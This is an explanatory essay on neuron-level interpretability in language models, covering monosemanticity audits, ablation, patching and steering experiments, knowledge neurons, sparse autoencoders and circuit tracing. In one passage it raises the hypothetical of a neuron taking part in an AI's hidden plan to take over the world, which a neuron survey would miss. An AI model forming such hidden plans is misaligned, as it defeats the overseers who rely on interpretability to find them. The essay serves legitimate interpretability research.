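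The best example in these passages is a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr". It also responded to some Bengali text and to long strings of characters in web addresses, which seemed to be the arbitrary mixture Cammarata had been looking for. The strings were in Base64, a way of rewriting data with a limited set of characters, in which "pro" at the start of a string becomes "cHJv". When he decoded them he found "pr" words, and the Bengali also translated to "pr" words. A description based on ordinary English text had correctly predicted something surprising about text that looked very different. The evidence would be even stronger with a count of similar strings that decode to other words and don't activate the neuron.

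Researchers could test the general claim by training the same architecture several times from different random starting points. Cammarata notes that under superposition a network could have packed its concepts in many almost equally good ways. Superposition would therefore tend to produce different groupings each time, whereas groupings based on similarity should recur. However, toy models also tend to combine features that never occur together, and that pattern could repeat across training runs too. The features in a recurring group would have to be similar in some way that researchers had defined in advance, not merely unlikely to appear in the same input. Researchers could also examine saved copies of a model from different stages of training, where an offshoot should appear after the main meaning and the intermediate steps should be visible.

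### Why the percentages do not form a trend

In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata also reports a result for the language model GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The passages in thezvi describe a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. It found that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says that he and his colleagues found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

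| Result | Model | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic explanation predicts activations with a correlation of at least 0.7 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons, chosen at random | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots |

Mowshowitz, who admires the work, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other is not a fifty-fold gain. The 2023 study set a threshold for how accurately a neuron's activations could be predicted. The later figures are the share of units with a main meaning, which a neuron can have even if nobody can predict its activations accurately. A neuron with a large offshoot, or one whose strength varies for unknown reasons, might meet the second criterion but not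 the first.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL show this most clearly. The model's weights have not changed since 2019, so the whole difference between 1.7% in 2023 and 70% in 2026 must come from better tools, better descriptions and a different criterion. The figures alone cannot show how much each contributed. Sampling error is minor, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

The 70% and 90% figures also come from different models and count different units. A neuron in GPT-2 XL effectively has only one pole, because its activation function never falls below about −0.17, while a gated neuron in Qwen3-32B has two. If 90% of poles have one main job, then both poles do in 80% to 90% of neurons, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Under the older standard, a neuron with two unrelated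 meanings was polysemantic, so many of them would not count as clean. Counting poles separately is reasonable given how gated neurons work, but it makes a high percentage easier to reach.

A like-for-like comparison would be simple to set up. Researchers could measure how much the descriptions have improved by using current tools to write new ones for the 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and scoring them by the 2023 procedure. They could also measure how much more lenient the "one main meaning" criterion is by applying it to the explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023.

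### A finding or a looser definition

Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what one requires of it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria in current research:

- the unit activates on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays one causal role in the computation;
- it has no smaller components.

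The same unit can meet one of these related criteria and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, fits a short description, and a reader can follow the chain from each meaning to the next. But it is an unreliable detector of the letters "iy", because it also activates on a phrase without them. It could be split into one part for the spelling and another for the phrase. Examples of what activates it cannot show whether it has one causal role, because that depends on what later layers do with its output.

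"One main job with related offshoots" is partly a finding and partly a change of definition. Many units do have a dominant theme, which we wouldn't expect if each responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. But counting a neuron as having one job despite its offshoots is a choice of definition. Cammarata is open about this. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he would still count a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit, because he thinks the network treats those meanings as alike. He also writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

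Taken too far, that remark would make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because any mixture could count as a neuron that nobody has understood yet. Cammarata does not rule out superposition by definition, since he lists it as a possible cause along with bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning. But people are good at finding connections after the fact, and language models may be better at it. One neuron he describes tracks "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That might be one precise concept, or just a phrase long enough to cover whatever appeared in the examples.

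The appendix to Goodfire's companion paper gives a small example of the same difficulty, a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The link could be spelling, since both words end in "-ado", or geography, since Colorado has tornadoes. Because plausible explanations are so easy to find, they should carry little weight without further evidence.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. Nordfors distinguishes neurons' contributions to language, to topic and to "archetypes", patterns such as a tipping point that recur in many fields. He finds that very few neurons serve only one archetype or topic. Each archetype involves 40,000 to 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons, and these sets overlap.

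The two results are compatible, because Nordfors starts from broad categories he chose beforehand. A neuron for sudden change might have one narrow job and still contribute to texts about ecosystems, parliaments and cell biology. His own example of an unusually specialised neuron responds mostly to tipping points and a little to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, where tipping points often come up. On Cammarata's criterion, it would probably count as having one main job with related offshoots. Nordfors works alone and doesn't disclose how he maps neurons, so his figures deserve some caution. But they do show that whether a neuron looks clean or mixed can depend on whether the researcher looks for a unifying theme or asks which concepts it serves.

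### What a blind test would show

A blind test could distinguish neurons that have one main function from neurons that only seem to because labelers are good at finding themes. Researchers would shuffle the top examples of two unrelated neurons into one list, then mix fake units made this way with real ones. People or models who did not know which units were fake would then judge whether each one had a single main function.

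The rate of false positives would show how far to trust the headline figure. Let s be the true share of units with one main job, and let f be the share of fake units that the judges wrongly accept. If they accept every genuine unit, and accept other real mixtures as often as the fake ones, the share they report is

a = s + (1 − s) · f

so that s = (a − f) / (1 − f). With a reported share of 90%, judges who accepted 20% of the fakes would imply a true share of 87.5%. If they accepted half of the fakes, it would be 80%, and if they accepted 80%, only 50%. A figure of 90% therefore means little until one knows how often the same procedure finds a theme where none exists.

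Besides unity, the test would measure whether the descriptions are accurate. One person writes a description from some of a neuron's examples, and another, who has seen only the description, predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. The new inputs should include weak activations and near misses, such as V-shaped objects that don't activate the cat-and-car neuron. Even a vague description would be enough to distinguish easy alternatives, such as a passage about car repair and one about medieval music. Applying the whole procedure to random mixtures of neurons would also show whether individual neurons are special. If the mixtures were just as describable, the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found would be a likely explanation.

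The companion paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026 and takes up several of these points. Cammarata is one of its five authors. They conclude that neurons in the MLP layers are sparse, concisely describable and predictable units of computation. They use AI agents to write the descriptions and evaluate them by detection, simulation, mode classification and input synthesis. In such evaluations, detection generally means deciding which inputs activate the neuron, and simulation means predicting how strongly. Input synthesis means using the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. The paper also includes random-direction baselines.

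Tigges and colleagues trace the subcircuits through which other parts of the model activate a neuron and group these into modes, rather than asking whether the neuron has one meaning. A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. Its modes are easier to check than whether its top examples share a theme, because two sets of inputs might look alike to a person and still activate the neuron through different routes. They also discuss how to restore a model's reasoning after removing weak activations, using "double-negative" activations, in which both of a gated neuron's readings are negative. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B showed its clearest pattern in these cases. If reasoning depends on activations that are usually weak, a survey of the strongest ones will miss something important.

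### How other researchers responded

Much of the early enthusiasm came from OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon said the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, congratulated Cammarata on what might be one of the most important days in deep learning. Ball is more guarded in his longer discussion in Hyperdimensional, where he grants that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

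Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Evžen Wybitul contrasted the excitement of OpenAI staff outside the field with the reaction of interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought the essay was "fine". Gao worked on the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, so he knows the older measure well.

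Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays two harsher judgements from *MIT Technology Review*. Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He may well be using "understand" in ARC's sense, which could explain the apparent conflict with the figure of 90% of poles. ARC had formulas for five neurons in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network and still did not count the network as understood. By that standard, describing each of a model's neurons in a short phrase would be only a small start.

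Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, answered with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky slightly lowered his estimate of the probability of disaster. Mowshowitz himself thinks that the work probably reveals something important about how language models form, and that it makes some tasks look easier, but he doesn't think it brings interpretability close to being solved.

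Nanda's other objection matters most for guarantees and would apply even if every label were correct. In Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a representation of socks. A survey of single neurons is badly suited to finding such cases. If two neurons are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, there is an 82% chance that the second is inactive in all of the top twenty examples for the first.

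In the passages in thezvi, Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved word constrains the ones that cross it. A description of a neuron has to fit the descriptions of the neurons that feed into it and of those that read its output, so mistakes should become visible as more of the network is described. He also thinks "deception" is only a useful starting point, because the parts that contribute to it probably have a finer structure that matters for alignment. He expects mapping the whole network and then measuring what one cares about to be easier than extracting deception directly. He labels the strongest form of this hope, that such work might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

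Defenders of neuron-level work could add that if pointed objects and socks together lead to something harmful, some later part of the model has to respond to the combination, and a complete map would include that part. This is right when that part is a single neuron and the survey's texts include the combination. But the construction by Hänni and colleagues shows that a layer can make a pair of features readable through many neurons, none of which responds only to that pair. And if the combination never occurs in the survey's texts, a neuron that responds to it will either seem inactive or get a label based on something else.

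## Experiments that change single neurons

A neuron can activate on every mention of a year even if no later part of the model uses that activation. Surveys that compare activations with text cannot detect whether the model uses an activation. Researchers therefore change a neuron's activation while the model is running and measure the effect on the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest change is ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at zero or at its average. Feucht and Bau describe two examples from image networks. Zeroing a single "snow" unit lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels.

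Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. A researcher records one neuron's activation on the second prompt and inserts it while the model processes the first. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. This test is more specific than ablation, which can make a model fail for many reasons.

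Steering raises or lowers an activation, often well beyond its usual range. Raising a neuron's activation adds more of its output vector to the residual stream. The effect can depend on context. In one image generator, activating door units added doors in sensible places but not in the sky.

Researchers need separate evidence for what activates a neuron and for what it does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts. One prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has the same effect in both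 prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neurons with similar inputs can have different effects. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that two neurons might both be labeled "numerical values" although one detects a number and the other, some layers later, compares two numbers.

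### Selective units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether the units that seem easiest to interpret also matter most. They scored each unit by how strongly it favours one class of image:

selectivity = (average on its top class − average on the rest) / (average on its top class + average on the rest)

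A unit that averages 9 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, the difference between the two averages divided by their sum. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage from ablating it. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In a much larger image network, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating the others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading.

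Class selectivity is only a rough proxy for interpretability. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to curves in many kinds of object, so they would probably have low class selectivity even though their meaning is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for such features.

Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's importance. If a classifier has 200 equally common classes and ablating a unit lowers accuracy on one of them by ten percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Gains on other classes can cancel even that drop, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore looked at the class that lost the most accuracy, and found that some units are important for particular classes. In the same test, random directions,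 each a mixture of many units, were less specialised than single units. This is some evidence that single units are natural parts of these image networks, although their advantage over random directions was small for overall accuracy.

The effect of ablation also depends on when researchers do it. Removing class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating neurons in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons.

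### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a language model's knowledge of a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on just two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and had little effect on other tokens. Niu, Liu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024).

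The search for such neurons gives each one a score. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is a, and let ā be its actual activation on the prompt. The score adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to ā:

score = ā · ∫₀¹ P′(γā) dγ = P(ā) − P(0)

The second step applies the fundamental theorem of calculus, which shows that the score equals the drop in the answer's probability when a researcher zeroes the neuron. Since the search picks neurons with high scores, we should expect zeroing them to make the answer less likely on the same prompts. The method also partly determines how few neurons it finds. The version that Niu and colleagues used adjusts a threshold until two to five neurons remain.

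Tests on words outside the search are more informative. Niu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in BERT, using phrases such as "those horses", and the same neuron turned up for every pair of words that included "these" or "those". Zeroing it also made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely and most singular ones more likely, so the neuron seems to be related to plurals. But "scattered" became less likely too, although it can also go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, which is not quite a rule of grammar.

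Zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. A word's probability can change a lot without changing the choice. If "those" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and "that" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, "those" is still more likely. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

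ROME, a related method, edits MLP weights instead of activations. It is much more reliable on the sentence it targets, but the change often fails to carry over to equivalent sentences. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns for producing tokens, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", but in practice a few neurons can influence how likely a model is to state a fact without controlling whether it does. Shone and Dunlap similarly report from more recent experiments that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, though it is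 harder to remove because someone has to find enough of those neurons.

### Testing labels that had scored well

Huang and colleagues tested labels from the 2023 survey of GPT-2 XL, in which GPT-4 described each neuron. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so they were testing some of the best labels available.

The first test was observational. GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fit a label and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons fit the labels. Labels with higher scores in the original survey did no better (correlation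 −0.1), though the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

Some errors suggest a better label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" often failed to activate on days that did not follow the word "on", and it did activate on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Another neuron, whose label described small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on "major" and "substantial". But most errors involved inputs that were unrelated to the label yet formed a coherent group, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero as active, so very weak activations could count against a label.

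The survey's scoring could easily miss such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label says "2000 and 2001". The survey scored each label on ten passages, only five of which were random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

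Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of the survey's labels contain "related to", and it is unclear, for instance, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

Huang and colleagues also trained a weighted sum of several neurons' activations to predict whether a text fit a label. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for perfect prediction.

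| Neurons combined | F1, neurons with the most similar labels | F1, random neurons from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single well-labelled neuron is much better than a random one, but sixteen random neurons together are better than the labelled one. Information about a concept is available from many neurons in a layer, including ones whose labels do not mention it.

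The second test used patching. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly on the test prompts, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. They paired up the prompts for each task, copied activations from one prompt to the other, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They chose which neurons to patch in three ways:

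- at random;
- by how confidently GPT-4's labels connected them with the concept;
- by how well their activations distinguished the relevant tokens from the others in the test prompts.

Changing neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels altered the answer about as often as changing random neurons, except that labels about numbers worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons by their activations worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

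This suggests that the labels were much of the problem, since another way of choosing neurons from the same model worked well. But 20% of that layer is more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

Even a high-scoring label is only a hypothesis about what activates a neuron. Using these labels to decide which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random. GPT-2 XL is an old model and labels have improved since 2023, but better prediction of activations would not show that the labels are a good guide to editing. Two of the tests that Tigges and colleagues use, detection and simulation, concern only activations.

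### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports an experiment on all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The site names no author, but credits earlier single-neuron experiments by someone called Sauers as its inspiration. (Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, built a separate version for Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931.)

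The experimenters pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" both times. Normally it answers that it is Qwen, a large language model. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

The pushes were very large. The experimenters added the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, scaled to 1.25 times the stream's typical length at that layer. When the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times the typical length, averaging about two attempts per push. At full strength, an added vector perpendicular to the existing residual stream makes up 61% of the squared length of the result. A neuron would rarely, if ever, contribute this much on ordinary text.

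The experimenters added the vector directly, so the neuron's input weights played no part. The sweep therefore tests directions in the residual stream rather than neurons as they normally operate. Random vectors of the same length might also produce personas, and the site's description of its method includes no such comparison. Without one, the 3.9% figure cannot show that the neurons' vectors differ from random ones. The reply produced by adding neuron 271's vector also does not show that the neuron represents smallpox. It might represent disease in general, or have no clear meaning in ordinary use.

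The site lists several other limits. The experimenters used only one prompt, and another AI model, Claude Haiku, classified the replies with no human check. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change if the same prompt runs in a different batch, but when the experimenters reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reappeared. The sweep is exploratory. It suggests which neurons might be worth studying, but careful experiments on them are still needed.

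Other recent work finds that single neurons can have strong effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steer open models about as well as trained steering methods do. The newsletter post *It’s not you, it’s your AI* describes a 2026 paper by Park and colleagues in which changing one neuron could reverse the investment recommendations of open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 4.

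Changing neurons can have side effects. *DPN-LE*, which proposes a method for editing a model's personality, finds that existing methods change the personality but lower the model's general performance, and that the neurons involved also contribute to general knowledge. An experimenter who measured only personality would miss the drop in performance.

Steering a neuron can have a large effect even when ablating it has a small one. Suppose a model scores "buy" 2 points above "sell", and one neuron contributes 0.1 of that lead. Ablating the neuron leaves a lead of 1.9, so the answer stays the same. Setting it to −30 times its normal activation changes its contribution to −3, which puts "sell" ahead by 1.1. Steering shows the effect a neuron can have when someone forces its activation, while ablation shows how much the model depends on it for a given input.

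### Backups and compensation

A neuron may be doing something even when ablating it has no effect. Two neurons might detect the same thing, with either one enough to produce the right answer, so that only ablating both reveals that they matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* gives this kind of redundancy as a reason single-unit ablation can mislead. Testing every pair would find such cases, but the neurons of Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs, and some redundant groups may contain more than two neurons.

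Researchers can instead ablate larger and larger groups of neurons. Morcos and colleagues did this, adding neurons to the group in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. How much a network depends on any small set of neurons therefore varies with what it has learned.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron. Suppose neuron A raises the correct answer's score from 1 to 3, and a later neuron adds 0.75 × ReLU(3 − s), where s is the score so far. Normally s is 3, so the later neuron adds nothing. If a researcher ablates A, s is 1, so the later neuron adds 1.5 and the final score is 2.5. The measured effect is 0.5, a quarter of what A contributed. Some compensation can occur even without such a neuron, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each later block processes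 it. Removing one large contribution can therefore make the remaining ones relatively larger.

Patching can separate these effects. If the researcher ablates A but holds the later neuron at its original activation of zero, the score falls by the full 2 points. This direct effect measures what A contributed on the original input. The 0.5-point total effect better predicts what would happen if developers removed A from the model.

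Ablation can also make a neuron seem more important than it is. In one of the toy models of superposition, a neuron sends an unwanted signal to output B, and a second neuron cancels it. Ablating the second neuron makes B rise sharply, which suggests that this neuron has an important function of its own. But in that case it only cancels the first neuron's side effect, and ablating both would leave B at zero.

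The value a unit is fixed at also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. A unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half has an average of 5, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 5 puts the network in a state that no input would produce, and some of the damage may come from that state rather than from the missing information.

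These problems are more serious for a guarantee than for an explanation of one behaviour. If ablating a neuron stops a harmful behaviour on every test prompt, some other prompt might activate a backup that stayed inactive in the tests. If ablating it has no effect, the backup might still fail on some other prompt, where the model depends on that neuron alone.

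## Neurons compared with learned features

Since 2023, many interpretability researchers have studied the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders learn, instead of the model's own neurons. This choice affects both how researchers describe a model and what they ablate, patch or steer in experiments. Several groups have compared neurons and learned features directly, and neurons did better than most of the field had expected.

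### How researchers train the dictionaries

An SAE converts a list h of a model's activations into a much longer list z of feature activations, and uses z to rebuild h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction in h that activates it, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the rebuilt list ĥ. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and adjust the SAE's weights to lower

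loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error, and S(z) is a penalty that grows with the feature activations, for example their sum. Suppose that activating a feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error on some token by 0.5. If α is 0.1, the weighted penalty is 0.2 and the feature is worth using. If α is 0.3, the weighted penalty is 0.6, and training pushes the SAE to leave the feature off. Newer designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z, often 32 or 64, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

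A transcoder has the same structure, but h is the MLP's input, and the squared error compares ĥ with the MLP's output. A researcher can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow a signal from one feature to the next. In a typical run, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 262,144 features to imitate a single layer of 10,240 neurons, using about 490 million tokens of text.

An SAE's training loss does not depend on whether a feature means anything to people or matches how the model works. Researchers still hoped for both, because if superposition is right and the model's features are sparse directions, a good sparse reconstruction should use those directions. Learned features got higher automated interpretability scores than neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski give as the main reason the field adopted them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained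 on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the hope of enumerative safety also assumes that a model has one objective set of features and that an SAE can find it.

### Scoring neurons as if they were features

An MLP already has the form of a dictionary, with neurons as its features and their output weights as its decoder vectors. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the neurons of five language models on SAEBench, a set of tests built for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used either all the neurons or only the ten most active at each token.

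The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description, whether a unit will be active. The probing score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the units to detect a property such as sentiment.

| Units | Interpretability | Probing | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 70% |
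| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 100% |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 16% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 100% |

Ye and colleagues see no substantial difference between the methods, because the gaps are small compared with the variation between layers and settings. But the last row shows that the scores cover only a small part of the scale, since even neurons that have learned nothing score 0.679 for interpretability. The SAE scores 0.10 higher than that, and the full set of trained neurons scores only 0.03 higher.

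Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap, but those ten do worse than random neurons at probing and explain only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output. The lack of an error term is therefore an advantage only when a researcher uses every neuron. Keeping ten per token to make the model readable leaves a larger error than the SAE does.

Other tests showed clearer differences between the methods. SAEs sometimes develop a specific feature, such as one for "lion", that stops a general feature, such as one for words starting with L, from activating when it should. This rarely happened with neurons. SAEs were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues call those scores highly unstable.

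One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each unit was. Between 8 and 11 of each kind represented a concept. Another 16 transcoder features responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word, compared with 6 neurons. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, a far worse result than in Cammarata's audit of a different model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAEs also score well on interpretability when the network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions largely overlapped. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding with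 new random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores for this control fell to about chance.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most positions, and even a random network gives different words different activations. An SAE can then find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained from random networks by counting how many different tokens activated each feature. In later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. A high interpretability score therefore cannot show that a unit reflects something the model learned. The random neurons in the table show that this applies to neurons as much as to SAE features.

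### Tracing circuits through neurons

Tests of what units do are more informative than scores for their descriptions. Arora and colleagues asked how many units a circuit needs to reproduce a behaviour. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs, but they treated the MLP's outputs, which have no privileged basis, as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden units instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

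They closed the remaining gap by improving the attribution method, which estimates how much each unit contributes to a score m. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so ablating each one on every prompt would be slow. A cheaper estimate is

attribution = (activation on this prompt − activation on a contrasting prompt) × (rate at which m changes with the activation)

The rate at a single point can be misleading because a neuron's effect is not linear. Integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge-neuron scores, averages the rate over several points, but this is noisy in deep models. Its replacement, RelP, calculates the rate in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to reproduce the step's original output on that prompt. When the model multiplies two quantities, each gets half the credit.

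In the toy example, the gated neuron's readings were g = 2 and u = 1. Swish turns 2 into 1.76, which is 0.88 times its value, so RelP writes the activation as 0.88 × g × u = 1.76. Each reading then gets half the credit, or 0.88. The two shares add up to the whole activation, so no credit is lost or counted twice as the calculation moves back through the layers. Arora and colleagues use the simplified copy only to choose neurons, and test the resulting circuit in the real model.

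The researchers tested subject-verb agreement in sentences from four templates. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested them on 40 others. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 neurons, or about 0.04% of the model's total, gave nearly perfect results both when the researchers kept only the circuit and when they removed it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

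These numbers understate how complex the circuits are. The attention blocks kept running throughout, so the neurons did not produce the behaviour alone. The circuits also have far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read, to reach 80% faithfulness.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

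To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found these steps in one model using transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. From the resulting 257 neurons, they chose 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

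| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step. This steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state".

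One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. These changes in activation are much smaller than those in the Qwen3-8B experiment, so they are better evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary use.

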